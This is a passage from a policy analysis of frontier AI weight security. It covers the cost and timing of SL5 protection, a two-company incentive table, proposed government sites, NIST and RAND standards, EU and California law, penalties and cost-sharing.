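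The plan is attractive because most of the rules that slow research are in the last column. Preparation mainly costs money, and some of the expense recurs because staff leave and those who stay need regular rescreening. If the more secure chips are also slower, the company's work slows from the day it installs them.

The worked example gives a rough idea of what preparation is worth. With a 1% chance that a theft leads to catastrophe, a year of strong security brought the public a net gain of $23.2 billion. If preparation costs $3 billion and shortens the time to SL5 from 36 months to six, the extra 30 months of protection would be worth $58 billion. Preparing would then be worth the money if there is more than about a 5% chance that the company will need SL5. A company that bears only 1% of the damage would never switch SL5 on, so it has no reason to pay for preparation.

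Some security can't wait until a company activates SL5, because activation doesn't recover weights that have already been stolen. It may not remove an intruder either, since the company could carry a corrupted program or a tampered chip into its new enclave. A company that plans to activate SL5 in 2029 therefore has to check the equipment it buys and keep reasonably strong protection until then.

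It also needs practice, because staff who had never worked under the rules would have to learn them just when mistakes would do the most harm. According to MATS, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier laboratories, and these centres could be used for rehearsals as well as for testing equipment.

### If the capability comes first, or nobody decides

The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably reach the thresholds for automated research before anyone reaches SL5. If OpenAI has its automated researcher by March 2028, as it plans, and SL5 becomes available at the end of that year, the model will go without SL5 protection for nine months. If SL5 takes until the end of 2029, the gap will be 21 months.

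A laboratory caught in that gap would need somewhere to keep the model temporarily. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 report on weights, proposes small government pilot sites that could run finished models but not train large new ones. The sites would mainly test security technology, but they could also hold a model whose developer discovered its importance only after training. RAND thinks a centre for finished models could be built now. Such a centre would also protect the weights, but the company could hardly continue its research on the model there.

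The plan also fails if SL5 is ready and nobody activates it. Deciding to activate it becomes harder as the model becomes more useful, because the same slowdown then means losing more progress. Managers would have good reasons to wait for clearer evidence or for a competitor to go first.

Tying activation to an official finding about the model could make this worse, because it would create pressure to avoid the finding, the same pressure Karnofsky saw in Anthropic's old promise. A board could instead set a date for activation and require management to justify any postponement publicly. The date might be too early or too late, but delay would then require a decision.

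### The two-company problem

Waiting for a competitor to go first can be rational. Google says its security recommendations work only if the whole field adopts them, and an example with two companies shows why a company might not want to act alone.

Suppose two companies have equally good models, and strong security would slow either one by 3.6 months a year. As calculated earlier for two companies, the chance of at least one theft is 75% if neither secures its model, 55% if one does and 19% if both do. A theft from either hurts each company as much as falling eight months behind. The table shows each company's position in months, counting only the race between the two and the expected harm from theft.

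| | B secures its model | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A secures its model** | A: −1.5; B: −1.5 | A: −8.0; B: −0.8 |
| **A does not** | A: −0.8; B: −8.0 | A: −6.0; B: −6.0 |

A does better by not securing its model, whether B secures its own (−0.8 instead of −1.5) or not (−6.0 instead of −8.0). B faces the same choice, so both companies end up at −6.0, although both would prefer the −1.5 they would get if both secured their models.

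How hard the problem is to solve depends on how much a theft would hurt. By securing its model, a company lowers the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points if its rival is unprotected and by 36 points if its rival is protected. It has to weigh that against 3.6 months of delay, which gives three cases:

- **Harm below 10 months.** Neither company secures its model, even if the other does, so an agreement needs penalties.
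- **Harm between 10 and 18 months.** Each secures its model if it is confident that the other will. An agreement is enough, provided each can check on the other.
- **Harm above 18 months.** Each secures its model whatever the other does.

Google's condition fits the middle case best.

The description fails when a theft hurts only the company that suffers it, for instance because the thief uses the model to take its customers. Security then lowers that company's own risk by 40 points whatever its rival does, so the company would secure its model if a theft set it back by more than nine months. Measures that slow a company only a little also don't require an agreement. Even if a theft did eight months of harm, shared by both companies, each would accept a slowdown of up to 1.6 months a year, or 13%.

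Real companies have done more than the table predicts. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work in 2026 to improve security, though no agreement required it. The case for leaving security to the market is that developers want to protect their intellectual property and reputation, and many have the money and expertise to do so. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) present this case in a RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, but doubt that these incentives are enough to protect against states. Nevo gives an example of a danger the market would miss. If a foreign state hid a back door in a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits would not suffer.

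A foreign competitor makes an agreement less attractive. If both American companies secure their models, both fall 3.6 months behind a Chinese laboratory that does not. If they minded that as much as losing ground to each other, their result from cooperating would worsen from −1.5 to −5.1, only slightly better than −6.0.

### What each remedy offers

| Remedy | Who pays | Level it reaches | What it gives up | Status in December 2026 |
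|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government sprint | Mostly taxpayers | SL5 | Company control over the site | Proposal |
| NIST guidelines for AI data centres | Taxpayers for the text; companies for the measures | None specified | Any power to compel | Early draft; comments closed on 25 September |
| RAND's SL3 controls | Companies | SL3 | Protection against leading states | Published in August; voluntary |
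| Mandatory federal standards | Companies; taxpayers for inspectors | Could cover states | Some speed; easy entry for small developers | Illustrative proposal that needs a new law |
| EU and California law | Companies | Mostly left to the company | A fixed level | Duties began in August 2025 (EU) and January 2026 (California) |

Nevo's sprint would last two to three years, with the White House coordinating the agencies. Only a government can do much of this work. The military could release technology that protects chips against tampering, some of which it has kept from industry. Congress could create exceptions to employment law so that AI companies can screen staff more thoroughly, as nuclear plants do. Every quarter, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and the credentials of real employees.

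The sprint would end with full-scale SL5 data centres, after a feasibility study and the pilot sites. The government would own these centres and run them with private partners, much as it runs the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo expects them to cost tens of billions of dollars. In the worked example, delay costs one company $10 billion a month, so a $30 billion site would cost as much as a three-month delay.

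A shared site would spread that cost, but a thief who got in might find several companies' models in one place. Public ownership doesn't guarantee safety either, as the theft of millions of security clearance forms from the US Office of Personnel Management showed. The site would also have to grow with the largest training runs, or companies would outgrow it.

### Standards without penalties

Common standards cost the public much less, but companies can ignore them. The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson follows from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST already has security guidance for scientific supercomputers, so the draft covers how AI data centres differ from them. It divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management.

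One difference is scale. Hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and the draft warns that the centres' complexity and speed make it hard to spot abnormal activity as it happens. An attacker's interference could presumably be mistaken for a routine fault. The draft mentions limits on the rate of data transfer for some high-security centres, and air gaps in some cases. But it is a threat analysis with basic recommendations, meant to prepare for later guidelines, and a company could not use it to judge when it had done enough to stop a state.

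RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against 31 of the most feasible attack techniques. RAND expects a company to need six to 12 months to put them in place, so a developer that began when the report was published in August 2026 would finish between February and August 2027. The leading laboratories are reportedly near SL3 already and should need less time. The list may therefore be most useful to smaller developers and to suppliers that handle other companies' weights.

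RAND took the controls from the same NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft uses, so a company could build on them later. A standard alone doesn't change the incentives in the two-company table. It helps most in the middle case, where each company would act if it were confident that the other would too. With a shared list, the companies can promise each other specific controls, and an outside auditor can check that they keep the promise.

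NIST may also help companies learn from one another's break-ins. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to examine how organisations should share evidence about attacks on AI systems. Better records of attempted thefts would improve estimates of the risk.

### Rules with penalties

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States makes private organisations protect dangerous or sensitive things, including nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that a security regime needs a capable organisation to run it, clear requirements, checks and penalties, and that neglecting any of these leaves gaps.

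The study then outlines four options for AI. Under the strictest, Congress would create a new institute in the Department of Commerce. Developers of high-risk models would register them and submit security plans, and the institute could inspect sites, test the defences by attacking them, and suspend operations. The study rates this option high on both security and compliance, but also as the most burdensome for industry. It rates a voluntary partnership between companies and government low on security and compliance, but as no burden on industry.

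Two options between these reward companies for good security. The government could buy AI only from developers that meet its standards, or an industry body could certify companies and publish a register. The first would cover only companies that want federal business, and some of them would give up the contracts if the requirements were too expensive. An industry certificate has the same weakness, since the main incentive to get one is the embarrassment of not having it. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they fit the two-company table well, because a company has made little commitment if it can leave whenever security becomes expensive.

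The table also shows roughly how large a penalty would have to be. A company gains 0.7 months by staying unprotected if its rival is protected, and 2.0 months if its rival is not. At $10 billion a month, that is $7 billion to $20 billion a year. A fine of a few million dollars would make no difference, but the threat of suspending operations for more than two months would be enough.

Existing laws fall well short of that. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The accompanying code of practice lets each signatory name the attackers it will protect against, but these must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

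California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. It sets no minimum level of security, and the highest fine is $1 million per violation. Developers have to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a foreign state could steal a company's best model without the company having to tell California. For weight security, the law mostly makes it riskier for a company to overstate its protection.

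Liability could add a larger penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a frontier developer's regulatory blueprint and finds that the blueprint's other duties depend on liability for severe harm to give them consequences. But the blueprint includes liability only as a principle and leaves others to set the legal standard.

Even a good standard would have a limit, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. In the worked example, a company worth $1 trillion could bear at most 10% of the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe. If 5% of thefts led to a catastrophe, the company would have to bear 8.4% of the cost for strong security to be worth the money, which is just within its means. If only 1% did, it would have to bear 42%, which is more than it could. A victim would also have to prove that the attacker had used the stolen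 model.

Someone must also check that companies comply. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry.

Mandatory rules also have a political weakness. Policymakers can point to past disasters when they regulate nuclear plants, but Mitch and colleagues note little precedent for serious harm to society from poor security at an AI company. Support for rules based on a forecast could fade if nothing happened for a few years. Even in the chemical industry, Congress let the legal authority for the rules expire in 2023.

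### The price of government involvement

A government that helps to protect a model may also want a say in who uses it. Berker (2026) reports in *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* that the US Commerce Secretary used export-control powers in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a selected group, reportedly about 100 organisations, while the company was still negotiating over Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news".

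The government did this without owning the data centres, so keeping the government out of security wouldn't preserve a company's independence. But if the best models ran in a government building, officials could restrict them without using export-control law. They could also use that control to favour one company or get the models for themselves. Companies would have more reason to accept public help if the contract set out the grounds on which the government could cut off access and who could review the decision.

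Government and developers can also cooperate in lighter ways. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The order describes this review as voluntary and selects models by their ability to carry out cyber attacks. Officials could learn early from such a review that a model needs strong protection, but the review itself doesn't protect the model.

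### Smaller developers and the division of the bill

Strict rules burden small companies more because much of the expense doesn't depend on company size. If a compliance programme cost $200 million a year, it would use up 1% of a $20 billion annual budget but 20% of a $1 billion one. Mitch and colleagues warn that this could keep new companies out of the market and recommend matching the requirements to each developer's risk and resources.

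Their example of a mandatory regime sorts models by the computing power used to train them. This would exempt most small developers, but a fixed threshold would soon exempt some dangerous models too. If better methods make computing power three times as effective each year, a developer could build an equally capable model two years later with a ninth of the computing power. Sorting models by tested capability would avoid this problem. A small company that built a top-tier model would then need strong security and might be unable to afford it, which is a good argument for a public site that several developers can rent.

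Companies should pay for security up to about SL3, and for whatever else protects their own lead, because they benefit from it directly. Taxpayers have a good reason to pay for the slow preparations that a company would not buy alone, such as tamper-resistant hardware, a vetting system and pilot sites. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about algorithmic insights, think companies might need government support and years of lead time for these same preparations.

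Paying companies for the slowdown after activation would be much harder to justify. At $10 billion a month, a 30% slowdown would cost each company $36 billion a year. A rule requiring them all to activate SL5 for comparable models would remove most of the competitive loss without a subsidy, at least among the companies it covered. It would not cover foreign laboratories unless their governments agreed to something similar.
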